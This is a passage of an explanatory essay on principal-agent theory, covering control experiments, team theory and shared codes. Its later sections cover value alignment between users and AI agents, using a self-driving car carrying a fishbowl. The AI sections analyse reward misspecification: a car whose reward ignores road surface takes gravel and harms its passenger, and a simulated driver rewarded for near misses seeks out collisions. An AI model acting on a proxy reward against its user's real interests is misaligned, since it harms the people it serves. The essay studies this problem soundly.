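With a minimum of 5 or 10, the principal did better by leaving the agent free. Only the highest minimum, 20, paid off, because it forced enough out of the selfish agents to make up for what the others held back. Most principals seem to have anticipated this reaction. Roughly seven in ten left the agent free when the minimum was 5 or 10, and about half did so when it was 20. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

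These agents had some concern for the principal but were not stewards, because they also had interests of their own. An agent who gave 40 units would leave both parties with 80, and one who cared only about their combined income would give all 120. In the middle group, agents who faced no minimum gave 23 on average, which left them with 97 and the principal with 46. Imposing a minimum seems to have reduced agents' concern for the principal.

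The experiment is designed so that neither side can misunderstand the task, since both know what a unit is and what the principal would like. They may still disagree about what the minimum means. The principal may see it as a precaution against the few agents who would give nothing, while the agent sees it as a judgement of him. A minimum meant to deal with a conflict of interest can therefore make the conflict worse.

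### The repetitions

The size of the effect has not held up well. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in a note also titled *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and described their replication as unsuccessful. In a larger study, *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) ran four repetitions of the versions with the lower two minimums, with 476 participants from student pools with different demographics. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of control. The result that a principal loses by imposing a modest minimum therefore does not seem to be general. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2011 study as the only replication and records the outcome as mixed.

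Kosfeld and Falk had also described workplace scenarios and asked people how motivated they would be, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues did get similar answers to the same questionnaire. To find out why the answers matched when the behaviour did not, they ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they decided. With the flat fee, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed the benefits.

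People may therefore express more resentment of control than they act on when acting on it costs them money. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which employees say that monitoring would ruin their motivation. However, this gap doesn't explain why the results differ from those of the original experiment, because those participants were also playing for money.

The way a principal justifies control may matter as well. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, modelled an agent who would feel guilty about falling short of what the principal expects of him. If she sets a minimum level of effort, he infers that she expects little and does only what is required. They suggest that agents are more likely to accept a minimum as legitimate if it is not aimed at one person, or if it protects something the principal already owns. Their model predicts a smaller loss of voluntary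 effort in both cases. For example, a gardener should take less offence at a rule that every gardener in the district must lock the tool shed than at a lock his employer installs the day after hiring him.

### How much loyalty is enough

Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how firms and contracts deal with opportunism, argued in 1985 that agency theorists need to assume only that some people are opportunistic some of the time and that it is hard to find out in advance who they are. The principal then needs safeguards even if most of the people she hires would never abuse her trust.

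This reply is stronger when misplaced trust can do more harm. If a self-interested manager can empty the company's accounts, misplaced trust might lose the principal 50 instead of bringing her 2. She should then trust a manager only if the chance that he is a steward is above about 95%. The repetitions of the control experiment also support the agency theorist. If control lowers a steward's performance by only 1 instead of 3, the original threshold of 57% rises to 80%.

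The calculation treats the share of stewards as fixed. In a 1996 critique of Williamson, the management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran argued that controls designed for opportunists can make people more opportunistic. Stewardship theory implies something similar, since it holds that managers respond to the kind of firm they work in. A principal who controls everybody may therefore see plenty of self-interest and conclude that the controls were justified. A single laboratory session cannot settle whether this happens, because the change might take years.

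But the fiduciary duty of loyalty protects a principal without suggesting that she distrusts a particular agent, because it applies to every agent from the first day. Benthall and Shekman add that the duty leaves the agent's power intact, because a court reviews his actions only afterwards. Review after the fact suits large betrayals, such as taking secret payments from suppliers for years. Suing a gardener who goes home at noon would cost far more than the lost hours, so the owner has to rely on everyday supervision, which a loyal gardener might resent.

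## Colleagues with one goal and a limited common language

Economists had a theory of perfectly loyal agents eighteen years before Ross published his theory of agency. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) started with an especially simple kind of organisation, the team, whose members all want the same thing. He and Roy Radner later published *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Nobody in a team shirks, exaggerates or takes gifts from outsiders, so bonuses and lawsuits have no purpose. The members still make mistakes, because each of them sees only part of the situation and telling the others takes time and money.

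### One payoff, different observations

Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, describes the general problem. A team faces unknown quantities, and everyone knows how likely each value is. Each member observes something about these quantities and then makes a decision. Beforehand, the team chooses a rule for each member that gives a decision for every possible observation.

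Let *θ* be the state of the world, *sᵢ* what member *i* observes and *rᵢ* that member's rule. With two members, the team chooses *r*₁ and *r*₂ together to maximise the expected value of

*u*(*r*₁(*s*₁), *r*₂(*s*₂), *θ*).

Maskin (2001) points out in *Roy Radner and incentive theory* that a team has only one payoff, *u*, whereas each agent in incentive theory has a separate one. Each member's decision rule can depend only on what that member knows. Without that limit, the team could work out the best decision for every state.

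The team may also be able to choose what its members observe. It can send someone to look, pay for a telephone line, or give a decision to whoever already knows most. Arrow contrasts this with older work on economic planning, in which all the relevant information eventually reaches the centre, so it hardly matters who decides. Who decides matters in a team because some differences in information remain.

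### Plants and pots

Arrow's own example involves managers who divide their resources between joint production and other uses. Suppose that Anna raises rose plants, Ben makes pots, and both care only about their combined income. Each morning, Anna has between 0 and 100 plants and Ben has between 0 and 100 pots. All numbers are equally likely, and Anna's is independent of Ben's. A potted rose sells for £4 at their stall, while a plant or a pot sells for £1 on its own elsewhere. They have to decide separately how many to send to the stall, where any plant or pot without a match earns nothing.

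If each knew the other's number, they would both send the smaller of the two and earn £167 a day on average. Arrow's result implies that, without that knowledge, they should use a common ceiling, with each sending everything up to the ceiling and selling the rest separately.

If the ceiling is a share *c* of 100, the chance that Anna has more plants than the ceiling is 1 − *c*, and the chance that both have more is (1 − *c*)². Raising the ceiling by one gains them £4 when both have more, but each gives up a £1 sale whenever their own number is above the ceiling. The best ceiling is where the expected gain equals the expected loss, so 4(1 − *c*)² = 2(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 0.5, or 50 plants and 50 pots.

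| Arrangement | Average daily income |
|---|---|
| Both sell everything separately | £100 |
| Ceiling of 25 | £133 |
| Ceiling of 50 | £142 |
| Ceiling of 75 | £138 |
| No ceiling | £133 |
| Anna tells Ben her number | £152 |
| Each tells the other | £167 |

(These figures ignore the small differences that arise because plants and pots come in whole numbers.)

When only Anna calls, she sends up to 67 plants and Ben matches them as far as he can. Her call adds about £10 a day, and a call back from Ben adds another £15. If a call in either direction costs £12, they should make both calls or neither. For a much larger class of team problems, *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) calculates "shadow prices on information", which also put a value on loosening the limits on what each member knows.

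### When neither can improve alone

In the best plan for a team, each member's rule must be the best one given the rules of the others. If Anna could improve the result by changing only her own rule, the plan would not be the best. This condition breaks a hard problem into smaller ones, and Arrow uses it to show that each manager needs a ceiling.

However, a plan can meet the condition and still be poor. Suppose Ben never sends more than 20 pots. Anna then has no reason to send more than 20 plants, because there would be no pots for the extra ones. If her ceiling is 20, Ben has no reason to raise his. Together they earn £129 a day, £13 less than they could. Neither gains by changing their ceiling alone when both have the same ceiling of 75 or less. This includes zero, where neither sends anything because the other doesn't. Above 75, Anna would gain by lowering her ceiling, because the chance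 that Ben has a pot for her next plant is below one in four.

Radner found conditions under which this cannot happen. His paper *Team Decision Problems*, first circulated as Radner and Marschak (1955) and published in 1962, covers teams whose members decide without first seeing the effects of one another's decisions. If the payoff is smooth and strictly concave in the decisions, so that its graph is a rounded dome, and each member's rule is best given the others' rules, then the rules together are best for the team. Where no step north, south, east or west leads up a smooth dome, the ground is level in every direction, and the only such point is the top. The payoff from potted roses has a crease where the numbers of plants and pots are equal. On a crease, every step in those four directions may lead down even though a diagonal step leads up. For Anna and Ben, the diagonal step is to raise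 both ceilings at once.

The condition can also fail when the payoff has several peaks. Two friends who want to meet may both go to the worse of two cafés, and neither can improve matters by going to the better one alone.

When the unknown quantities are normally distributed and the loss is quadratic, each member's best rule is a linear function of what that member observes. But team problems in general are NP-hard (*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*), so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Evstigneev and colleagues say that conceptual and technical difficulties slowed the theory's development, although the last two decades have brought substantial progress.

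### Which events deserve a precise word

Anna can tell Ben her exact number, but most messages at work are less precise. In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), Kenneth Arrow called the specialised language that members of an organisation share a "code". A code saves them time because a short expression can stand for something that would take an outsider a paragraph to explain. It also makes communication harder with anyone who hasn't learned the code. Arrow assumed that an organisation can determine which code its members use.

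Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, turned this idea into a model, which they published in a journal the following year. A salesman learns what a client's problem is and describes it to an engineer, who has to solve it. Both can learn only *K* words, so one word may have to cover several problems. The engineer then has to find out which of them the client has. If people use word *k* with frequency *pₖ*, and it covers *nₖ* problems, the average cost of finding out is

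*D* = *p*₁*d*(*n*₁) + *p*₂*d*(*n*₂) + … + *pₖd*(*nₖ*),

where *d*(*n*) is the cost of searching through *n* problems.

A lawn-care firm's receptionist might record the cause of each yellow lawn on a form with only two boxes. In the dry part of the country, drought causes 50% of cases, grubs 40% and fungus 10%. The specialist must check every cause that the ticked box covers. If drought has its own box and grubs and fungus share the other, he makes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 checks on average. If fungus has its own box instead, he makes 1.9.

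The best code therefore gives precise words to common events and vague words to rare ones. Crémer and colleagues prove this by showing that if a common event has a vaguer word than a rarer one, swapping the two events between the words shortens the search more often than it lengthens it.

The value of another word depends on how predictable the cases are. One box for everything would require three checks per lawn. A second box saves 1.5 checks in the dry region, but only 1.33 in a place where all three causes are equally common. A third box saves another 0.5 in the dry region and 0.67 in the other place. Where most cases are alike, a few words already save most of the checks, so a large vocabulary is more useful where cases vary.

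### Two departments and one form

Suppose the firm opens a branch in a damp region, where fungus causes 50% of cases, grubs 40% and drought 10%. With its own form, this branch would give fungus a separate box, and its specialist would also average 1.5 checks per lawn. If the two branches have equal numbers of clients, the combined frequencies are 30% drought, 40% grubs and 30% fungus. If they must also share a form, the best one has a separate box for grubs, which neither branch would have chosen, and both specialists average 1.6 checks per lawn.

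On average, a shared code cannot serve two departments better than the codes they would choose for themselves. Each department could have chosen the shared code, so its own choice must be at least as good. Crémer and colleagues use this to explain why firms don't keep growing. A larger firm can do more by combining its parts, but the parts need a common language to work together, and that language describes each part's own work less precisely.

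If a client is worth £100 and each check costs £40, a branch earns £40 per client with its own form and £36 with the shared form. Branches therefore need to treat at least 11% more clients for the shared form to be worthwhile. Suppose each specialist can treat one lawn a day, and each branch gets no clients on 30% of days, two on another 30% and one on the rest. Branches that can pass clients to each other treat about 13% more lawns, so they should share a form. If each branch instead gets no clients on 25% of days and two on another 25%, passing clients lets them treat only 8% more lawns, so they should keep their own forms.

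The firm could also hire a manager who understands both forms and translates whenever a client moves from one branch to the other. In the model, this is the best option when imprecise messages are fairly costly. If they cost little, the firm loses less by using a common code than by paying a translator, and if they cost a great deal, the departments do better working separately.

A compromise in which a specialist learns some words from each branch works surprisingly badly. Suppose he can remember five words and gets messages from two receptionists about six problems. If one receptionist groups the problems in pairs and the other in threes, he must learn three words from the first and two from the second, and every message leaves at least two possibilities open. If both receptionists and the specialist learn the same five words, four problems can each have their own word and only the other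 two share one. Crémer and colleagues acknowledge that their general result against such compromises is too strong, because in practice some people can learn more words than others.

Two cases fit the theory. In 1994, each Microsoft business unit had its own financial categories, and the company's eighteen human-resources databases classified people differently. According to Robert Herbold, then its chief operating officer, common categories let managers understand figures from any unit and make quick decisions. The four companies that designed the B-2 bomber agreed on common terms and definitions for parts, which reduced the need for a single authority to coordinate them. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it well. Herbold was describing a change he had helped to run, and Microsoft's German country manager thought his unit's categories captured important features of the local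 business.

### One word with two meanings

In the model, a limited vocabulary makes messages vague, but the listener always knows exactly what each word covers. The garden budget example shows what can happen when she doesn't. The garden's needs are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the gardener now wants exactly what the owner wants and can say only "low" or "high".

If both take "low" to mean below 0.5, she sets a budget of 0.25 when she hears "low" and 0.75 when she hears "high". Her expected squared error is then 1/48, or about 0.021, the lowest possible with two words.

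But suppose the gardener learned the words at a smaller garden that never needed more than 6,000 pounds. For him, "low" means below 3,000. That was the best place to split the range there, and it doesn't occur to him that the owner might split it anywhere else. She still assumes a split at 0.5. The loss then has two parts:

1. Splitting at 0.3 makes the messages less informative. Even a listener who knew about it and chose budgets of 0.15 and 0.65 would have an expected squared error of about 0.031.
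2. The owner chooses 0.25 and 0.75 instead. Whichever word she hears, her budget is 0.1 higher than it should be, which adds 0.1², or 0.01, and brings the total to about 0.041.

| Speaker | Speaker's split | Listener's budgets | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, with a shared code | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.021 |
| Biased by 0.1, and the listener knows it | 0.3 | 0.15 and 0.65 | 0.031 |
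| Willing, but the listener misreads him | 0.3 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.041 |

A misread word can do more harm than a known bias. Crawford and Sobel's biased expert, in the middle row, does less harm than the willing gardener because the owner knows about the expert's bias and allows for it.

A small misunderstanding can cause less error than an expert's bias. If the gardener splits at *k* and the owner assumes 0.5, her expected squared error is 1/48 + (*k* − 0.5)²/2. At *k* = 0.4 this is about 0.026, less than with the biased expert. The two errors are equal when *k* is about 0.36. Below about 0.15, she would do better to ignore the gardener and set a budget of 0.5 every year.

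The owner may find it hard to tell which problem she has. She expects to hear "high" in half of all years but hears it in about seven out of ten. To her, it looks as if the gardener is exaggerating, and she may respond with a cap. The extra "high" reports could also be due to chance, because even with a shared code she would hear "high" in at least seven years out of ten about 17% of the time.

Asking the gardener where "low" ends would reduce her error from 0.041 to 0.031, and agreeing to split at 0.5 would reduce it to 0.021. Letting him set the budget himself would eliminate the error. Since he shares her goal, she has no reason to keep the decision unless it also depends on something only she knows.

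### Helicopters that were not aircraft

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq's no-fly zone, killing everyone aboard. Crémer and colleagues retell the story from a book by Scott Snook. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots did not. The Air Force pilots therefore expected no American helicopters in the zone, while the Army pilots did not think they were disobeying an order by flying there. The two services also used the abbreviation AOR ("area of responsibility") in opposite senses, with the Army using it to mean the area outside northern Iraq.

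Investigators blamed no individual and found serious failings in the organisation. The words were only part of the cause. The services had also interpreted the rules for electronic identification differently, so the helicopters' signals did not mark them as friendly. The radar plane's crew thought they were responsible for aeroplanes but not helicopters.

Nobody on either side had any reason to want this outcome, so it was not a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense. A larger vocabulary would not have been enough to prevent it, since both services already had a word for helicopters. They needed to discover that they used "aircraft" differently, but the order seemed clear to everyone, so they had no reason to check.

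### How a code comes to be shared

Team theory removes the conflict of interest but keeps the shared-model assumption. *Team Decision Theory*, by Mahajan and Yüksel, defines a team as a group whose members share a goal and agree on the possible actions and the probabilities. Anna doesn't know how many pots Ben has, but she knows the number is between 0 and 100, and both would count a cracked pot the same way. In the model of codes, the salesman and engineer also agree on what every word means before they meet their first client.

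Crémer and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to companies that deliberately set their own codes, and to work by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which evolution selects efficient languages. They leave open how the analysis would change if people chose codes independently. An earlier version of their paper found that, in that case, a shared code suits early adopters too well, and too few groups may adopt one because each ignores the benefit to the others. The code for the B-2 was very similar to one that Northrop, one of the four companies, already used. These problems bring back a conflict of interest, since they arise partly because each group puts its own convenience first.

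People who share a goal can also develop a code through practice. In experiments that began with Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer in 2003, participants had to tell each other quickly which picture they were looking at. With repetition, they developed short expressions and got better at the task. In a later experiment, merged groups eventually performed as well as groups that had not merged. But these participants could describe each picture perfectly given enough time.

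The owner and her gardener could do something similar with their two words if both saw the results. Suppose she finds out each year what the garden needed and learns to set budgets of 0.15 and 0.65. The gardener sees from these budgets that a garden needing 0.35 now does better if he says "low", so he moves his split to 0.4. She adjusts to 0.2 and 0.7, he moves to 0.45, and they approach the best code without discussing it. This takes many years of wrong budgets, but each one does only limited harm. The owner's reaction would also have taught the gardener what she meant by "weeds", but only after he had pulled up the foxgloves.

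## An artificial agent that senses the world in different terms from its user

An employer can show a gardener which plants count as weeds because both of them can see the plants. A machine may have no sensor for what its user cares about, so the user can't teach it by pointing. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) restated the principal-agent problem for this situation. Their principal is typically a user, and the agent is a technology with limited perception and actions. The two start with different values and "lack a common problem frame". Shapiro and Shachter identify necessary conditions for trust between such different parties and prove that it is always possible to create them.

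Shapiro and Gervasio (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, describe the conditions in more detail and trace the proof to Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis. Shapiro's interest in the subject dates to at least Schoppers and Shapiro (1997), *Designing Embedded Agents to Optimize End-User Objectives*.

### A fishbowl on the back seat

Suppose a woman takes her goldfish in a self-driving car. She is afraid the bowl will spill, which would lower her utility by 100 units. The car's only sensor is an accelerometer that classes each manoeuvre as gentle or hard, so it cannot detect fish or water. A gentle manoeuvre spills the bowl with probability 0.02 and a hard one with probability 0.30, but a hard manoeuvre also saves her time worth 8 units.

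The passenger and the car describe the same drive with different variables. Let *y* stand for hers, such as whether the bowl has spilled and how much time she has saved, and *x* for the car's, which is either "gentle" or "hard". Her utility *U* depends on *y*. The reward *R*, the number that the car tries to make as large as possible, can depend only on *x*. Shapiro and Gervasio describe two kinds of alignment between them:

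- **Structural alignment** means that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that its own reward also depends on.
- **Functional alignment** means that the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer. Given structural alignment, designers can achieve it by setting the reward for each situation the agent perceives equal to the utility the user expects in that situation.

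The passenger's expected value is −0.02 × 100 = −2 when the accelerometer reads "gentle" and 8 − 0.30 × 100 = −22 when it reads "hard". With these two numbers as its rewards, the car drives gently, which helps protect a fish that it cannot detect.

Rewards of 0 and −10 would work equally well for a single choice, because the car and the passenger only need to rank gambles in the same order, as with Ross's investor and adviser.

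### Why the car's ranking matches hers

Let *a* be an action, such as pressing the brake lightly. The passenger wants the car to choose the action with the highest expected utility, E[*U* | *a*]. A short calculation shows that a car with the right reward will choose that action.

1. The expected utility of an action is an average over everything the car might perceive afterwards: E[*U* | *a*] = Σ P(*x* | *a*) E[*U* | *x*, *a*], where the sum runs over all values of *x*.
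2. Under structural alignment, the action makes no further difference to her utility once *x* is fixed. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It means that E[*U* | *x*, *a*] = E[*U* | *x*].
3. The designers set *R*(*x*) equal to E[*U* | *x*].
4. The sum in the first step is then Σ P(*x* | *a*) *R*(*x*), which is the reward that the car expects from *a*.

Every action therefore has the same expected value for the car as for the passenger. Suppose the brakes are unreliable and one light press in ten causes a hard stop. If that stop saves as much time as any other hard manoeuvre, a light press has an expected value of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−22) = −4 for both.

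The second step requires structural alignment. Without it, the passenger's expected utility depends on both *x* and *a*, and no reward based on *x* alone can reproduce that utility in every case.

The argument also applies to a whole journey if her utility is the sum of what she gains and loses at each moment, and if the car's earlier actions affect each moment only through what the car perceives at that moment. If each bend spills some water, so that the bowl gradually becomes harder to spill, the reward also has to depend on a record of earlier bends.

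### A gravel road that feels gentle

Suppose the car can also choose its route, and one road is covered in gravel. The small, rapid vibrations there raise the risk of a spill to 0.40, but the accelerometer still reads "gentle". The passenger's expected utility on this road is −40, while the car gets a reward of −2.

One day, roadworks force the car either to swerve hard and stay on the tarmac or to turn gently onto the gravel. The passenger would prefer the swerve, at −22, to the gravel, at −40. The car also scores the swerve at −22 but scores the gravel at −2, so it takes the gravel, which leaves her 18 worse off on average.

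The designers can't solve this by choosing better numbers for "gentle" and "hard", because the reward for gentle driving has to be higher than the reward for hard driving on an ordinary tarmac road and lower at the roadworks. Averaging the gravel into the figure for "gentle" doesn't help either. If a tenth of all gentle driving takes place on gravel, the average is −5.8, and the car still turns onto the gravel.

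Structural alignment has failed because the choice of road affects the bowl through the road surface, and the reward does not depend on the surface. A bonus that covers the roses but leaves out the soil has the same fault.

The missing sensor would do less harm if the car had no choice of route. Its manoeuvres could not change which surface it drove on, so the right reward for each sensor reading would be an average over the roads it travels on. The car would sometimes drive over gravel without detecting it, but no other reward could make it do better with the sensors it has. The passenger has a problem at the roadworks because the car can influence something it cannot sense.

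One fix is to add a sensor that distinguishes gravel from tarmac and give gentle driving on gravel its own reward of −40. The car then chooses to swerve. But cobbles and speed bumps would each need another sensor and reward.

A better fix might be to put a motion sensor under the bowl. Suppose the bowl spills half the time when the sensor registers strong shaking, and never otherwise. The designers can set a reward of −50 for strong shaking and 0 for none, and add 8 when the car's clock shows that it has saved time.

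| What the car does | Chance of strong shaking | Chance of a spill | Value of time saved | Expected reward and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives gently on tarmac | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | −2 |
| Manoeuvres hard on tarmac | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | −22 |
| Drives gently on gravel | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | −40 |

Shapiro and Gervasio call such a feature a surrogate, because it stands in for something in the user's frame that the agent cannot perceive. A good surrogate covers many causes. The car can learn how much cobbles shake the bowl, so nobody has to tell it that cobbles are bad for fish.

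The surrogate works only if shaking is the only way the car can harm the fish. If the car also controls the heating, it might overheat the water while warming the cabin to clear the windows. The reward would then have to depend on temperature too.

### Why the designers can always align the reward

Designers may not find a good surrogate, but they don't strictly need one. Shapiro and Gervasio point out that the perceived situation *x* can, if necessary, be the full set of the agent's actions and observations. The car affects the world only through its actions, so a reward that depends on all of them covers every way the car can affect the passenger's utility.

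The car at the roadworks cannot detect gravel, but it can detect that it has turned into Mill Lane, so the designers can give a separate reward for driving gently after that turn. This gives the car the right ranking even though it has no concept of a road surface.

Once the designers have structural alignment, they carry out what Shapiro and Gervasio call simultaneous assessment experiments. The designers might take the passenger and the car along Mill Lane together, note what the car perceives, and ask her how good or bad she expects the outcome to be. Her answer becomes the reward for that perception. If they repeat this for every situation the car can distinguish, they get functional alignment as well.

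In this procedure, only the designers need to know which of the car's readings occur together with which of the passenger's experiences. This correspondence replaces the shared model of the standard theory. The procedure doesn't require the passenger to know what an accelerometer is, or the car to have a concept of a fish.

### The "be all you can be" guarantee

Shapiro and Gervasio derive the "be all you can be" guarantee. Under this guarantee, an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and its designers know this before they release it to learn from its environment. This makes it possible to discuss the safety of a learning agent in terms of its reward, without first predicting everything it will learn to do. Shapiro and Gervasio expect the guarantee to make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents.

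The guarantee is relative to what the agent can sense and do. Suppose the fishbowl is in the car on half of all trips, and the car cannot tell which. Without the bowl, a gentle manoeuvre is worth 0 to the passenger and a hard one is worth 8. Averaged over all trips, a gentle manoeuvre is worth −1 and a hard one −7, so the aligned car always drives gently and the passenger gets −1 on average.

If the designers add a weight sensor to the back seat, the car can detect when the bowl is there and drive gently only then. The passenger gets −2 on half the trips and 8 on the rest, or 3 on average. Both cars are aligned and do all they can, but the one with the extra sensor is worth 4 more to her per manoeuvre. Shapiro and Shachter seem to have had such differences in mind, since they conclude with distinctions that let the principal rank the expected quality of an agent's behaviour.

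An aligned car may still spill the bowl. It may have too few sensors or bad brakes, and even its best available action may be dangerous. The guarantee rules out a different problem, in which the car could have served the passenger better but chose not to because its reward favoured something else.

### Four drivers and one driving skill

Shapiro and his colleagues tested reward-driven agents in a simulated car. They programmed the car in Icarus, a language for describing the behaviour of agents that learn. An Icarus program specifies which actions the agent may take in each situation. The agent learns to choose among them through reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that bring more reward over time.

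The division between permitted options and preferences is deliberate. The separation hypothesis, as Shapiro and Gervasio call it, is that an effective way to build intelligent agents is to encode the permitted options separately from the preferences over them. *Separating Skills from Preference* (Shapiro and Langley, 2002) describes an experiment in which four agents had the same driving skill but different rewards.

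The simulated freeway was a three-lane loop with several hundred cars and no exits. All but one followed fixed rules. The learning car sensed its target speed, the six cars around it, its distance from the cars ahead and behind, and whether it was safe to change lanes. It could speed up or slow down by two miles per hour, cruise, move one lane left or right, or brake in an emergency.

The car's program checked for problems in a fixed order. If a collision was about to happen, the car braked, regardless of its reward. If there was a slower car ahead, it could choose among cruising, slowing down and changing lanes. Next it dealt with its target speed, then with faster cars behind it. If there were no problems, it cruised.

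| Driver | Reward function | Behaviour after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Penalises departures from the target speed, since the driver wants to arrive on time | Followed the car ahead closely |
| Safe | Penalises a short time to impact with the car ahead or behind | Kept the greatest following distance and departed most from its target speed |
| Goldfish | Penalises speeding up, slowing down and changing lanes, since the driver imagines a fishbowl as luggage | Followed most closely and cut off other cars least often |
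| Reckless | Rewards near misses and penalises departures from the target speed | Sought out potential collisions |

Some of this behaviour follows directly from the rewards. The reckless driver sought out potential collisions because it was rewarded for near misses. Other habits emerged only through learning. The safe driver's reward doesn't depend on its target speed, but the driver readily changed speed to avoid possible collisions. The goldfish driver stayed close to the car ahead because a driver that resists changing speed tends to creep up on slower traffic. The program did not allow even the reckless driver to crash into the car in front.

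The results support the separation hypothesis, since changing only the reward produced four recognisably different drivers. They don't test alignment with a user, because the researchers wrote the four rewards themselves and no passengers said how they felt about the result. The owner of a real fishbowl might dislike the goldfish driver, because its reward doesn't depend on following distance, and a car that follows closely has less room to slow down gradually.

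### Twenty-four pairs against twenty thousand

*Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents* (Shapiro, Langley and Shachter, 2001) reports another experiment, in which two agents had the same reward but different programs. One had the structured driving program, and the other had a "flat" program that allowed every feasible action in every situation.

The researchers expected the structured agent to learn faster but end up with less reward, because its program ruled out many possible ways of driving. It learned about a hundred times faster, but it also drove better and was still ahead after 250,000 learning steps.

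They found the explanation after generating the learning curves, when they counted the situation-action pairs in each program. The structured program had exactly 24 and the flat one had more than 20,000, over 800 times as many. Since the learning algorithm searches through possible sequences of actions, the flat agent could not find the better way of driving in a reasonable time. It might have caught up in a much longer run, because it could do everything the structured agent did.

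The smaller program also helps with alignment. Shapiro and Gervasio note that the reward is irrelevant wherever the program leaves the agent no choice. Designers can therefore deal with some dangers by restricting the program instead of adjusting the reward. They could forbid the fishbowl car to use gravel roads, which would restore structural alignment without a new sensor, but the car would then have to avoid gravel even when the goldfish was at home.

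But the restrictions have to be right. If the programmer leaves out a manoeuvre that would have been best for the passenger, the car cannot learn it, no matter how closely its reward matches her utility.

### The number of questions

Including all of the agent's actions and observations in *x* makes alignment possible but may take an impractical number of assessments. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that the assessment problem can become quite large without good surrogate features, and say they were looking for ways to reduce the effort.

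Suppose the car has ten yes-or-no sensors. It can then tell 1,024 situations apart, and at one question a minute the passenger would need about 17 hours to assess them all. With twenty sensors, it could distinguish more than a million situations, and she would need about two years of answering questions day and night. A record of past actions would multiply the number of situations again.

The passenger has to answer far fewer questions if the reward is linear. Each sensor then adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the passenger has to set only twenty weights. The four freeway drivers had linear rewards. But gravel and hard braking together may be much worse for the bowl than the sum of their separate effects, and a linear reward based on those two readings would not account for the extra harm.

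Additional sensors make the car less likely to affect something its reward leaves out, but they also create more situations to which designers must assign a number. A motion sensor under the bowl avoids much of the difficulty because one reading replaces a long list of roads and manoeuvres.

Later research suggests that specialists often design flawed reward functions for autonomous driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) devised eight simple sanity checks, applied them to reward functions from earlier work, and found flaws in nearly all of them. It also notes that reinforcement learning research often takes the reward function as given, although the correct one is rarely clear in practice. These findings make it doubtful that designers will find a suitable reward if they write it by hand, but they do not refute Shapiro and Shachter's proof, which establishes only that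 such a reward exists and can be constructed.

### Whose probabilities go into the reward

The passenger's expected utility combines how bad she thinks a spill is, on which she is the authority, with how likely she thinks it is, which she may get wrong. Suppose she believes that a hard manoeuvre spills the bowl only 5% of the time. She then values a hard manoeuvre at 8 − 5 = 3, so the designers give it a reward of 3, and the car drives hard.

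The true value is still −22, so she loses 20 on average each time the car manoeuvres hard instead of gently. The car does exactly what she would have chosen, so it seems to be aligned by Shapiro and Gervasio's definition, which sets the reward equal to the human's expected utility. That most naturally means the utility she expects given her own beliefs.

The designers could replace her estimate with a measured one, perhaps by driving with a bowl of water and counting the spills. The car would then serve her interests better but would no longer always choose the action she prefers. If she knew about the measurements, she would probably accept them, and her preferences would match her interests again. The two would still differ if she had seen the evidence and did not believe it.

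Her estimate doesn't need to be very accurate in this example. If *p* is the chance that a hard manoeuvre spills the bowl, it is better than a gentle one only when 8 − 100*p* is more than −2, which means *p* is below 10%. Any estimate above that leads to gentle driving, so she could say 15% or 60% and the car would behave the same way on tarmac.

A good surrogate also makes less depend on the passenger's beliefs. With the motion sensor, the car learns from experience how often each manoeuvre and road shakes the bowl. The passenger only has to estimate how often a shaken bowl spills, which she can check at home.

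### Corrections from the back seat

Designers could let the passenger complain during the drive instead of asking her about every situation in advance. Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine Icarus with ideas from adaptive interfaces, programs that learn a user's preferences from ordinary use. One of these, INCA, helps people schedule the response to a hazardous materials accident. It offers several schedules, and when the user picks one, it adjusts the weights it gives to the schedules' features.

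In the planned version of Icarus, a passenger in an automated limousine says "Slow down!" or "Change lanes to the right!" whenever she disagrees with what the car is doing. If the car is cruising when she tells it to slow down, and slowing down is a legal option, it obeys and adjusts its estimates so that slowing down has a higher value than cruising in that context. The plan also lets passengers give broader advice, such as "Go around that guy!", and leave the car to work out how.

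This requires fewer answers from the passenger, but she and the car may still interpret "that context" differently. Suppose she shouts "Slow down!" when the car reaches gravel. If the car has no sensor for the road surface, it will associate her order with what it can detect, such as a clear road and gentle driving. It may then slow down on the next stretch of smooth tarmac, and she will have to correct it again.

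Shapiro and Gervasio predicted something like this. They expected corrections to become rarer until the car reached the best behaviour it could express within its legal skills. They also expected that giving its estimates more parameters would slow learning but leave fewer corrections in the end. These were hypotheses for a planned experiment, and the paper reports no results for them.

### An agent that does not adopt its reward

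The analysis so far assumes that the agent tries to maximise the reward its designers give it. Suppose the passenger replaces the car with a human chauffeur and pays him the car's reward on top of a fixed wage, so that he loses 2 for a gentle manoeuvre and 22 for a hard one. He enjoys fast driving, and a hard manoeuvre gives him pleasure worth 25. A hard manoeuvre is therefore worth 3 to him and a gentle one −2. He drives hard, even though his pay matches her utility perfectly, because pay is only part of what he wants.

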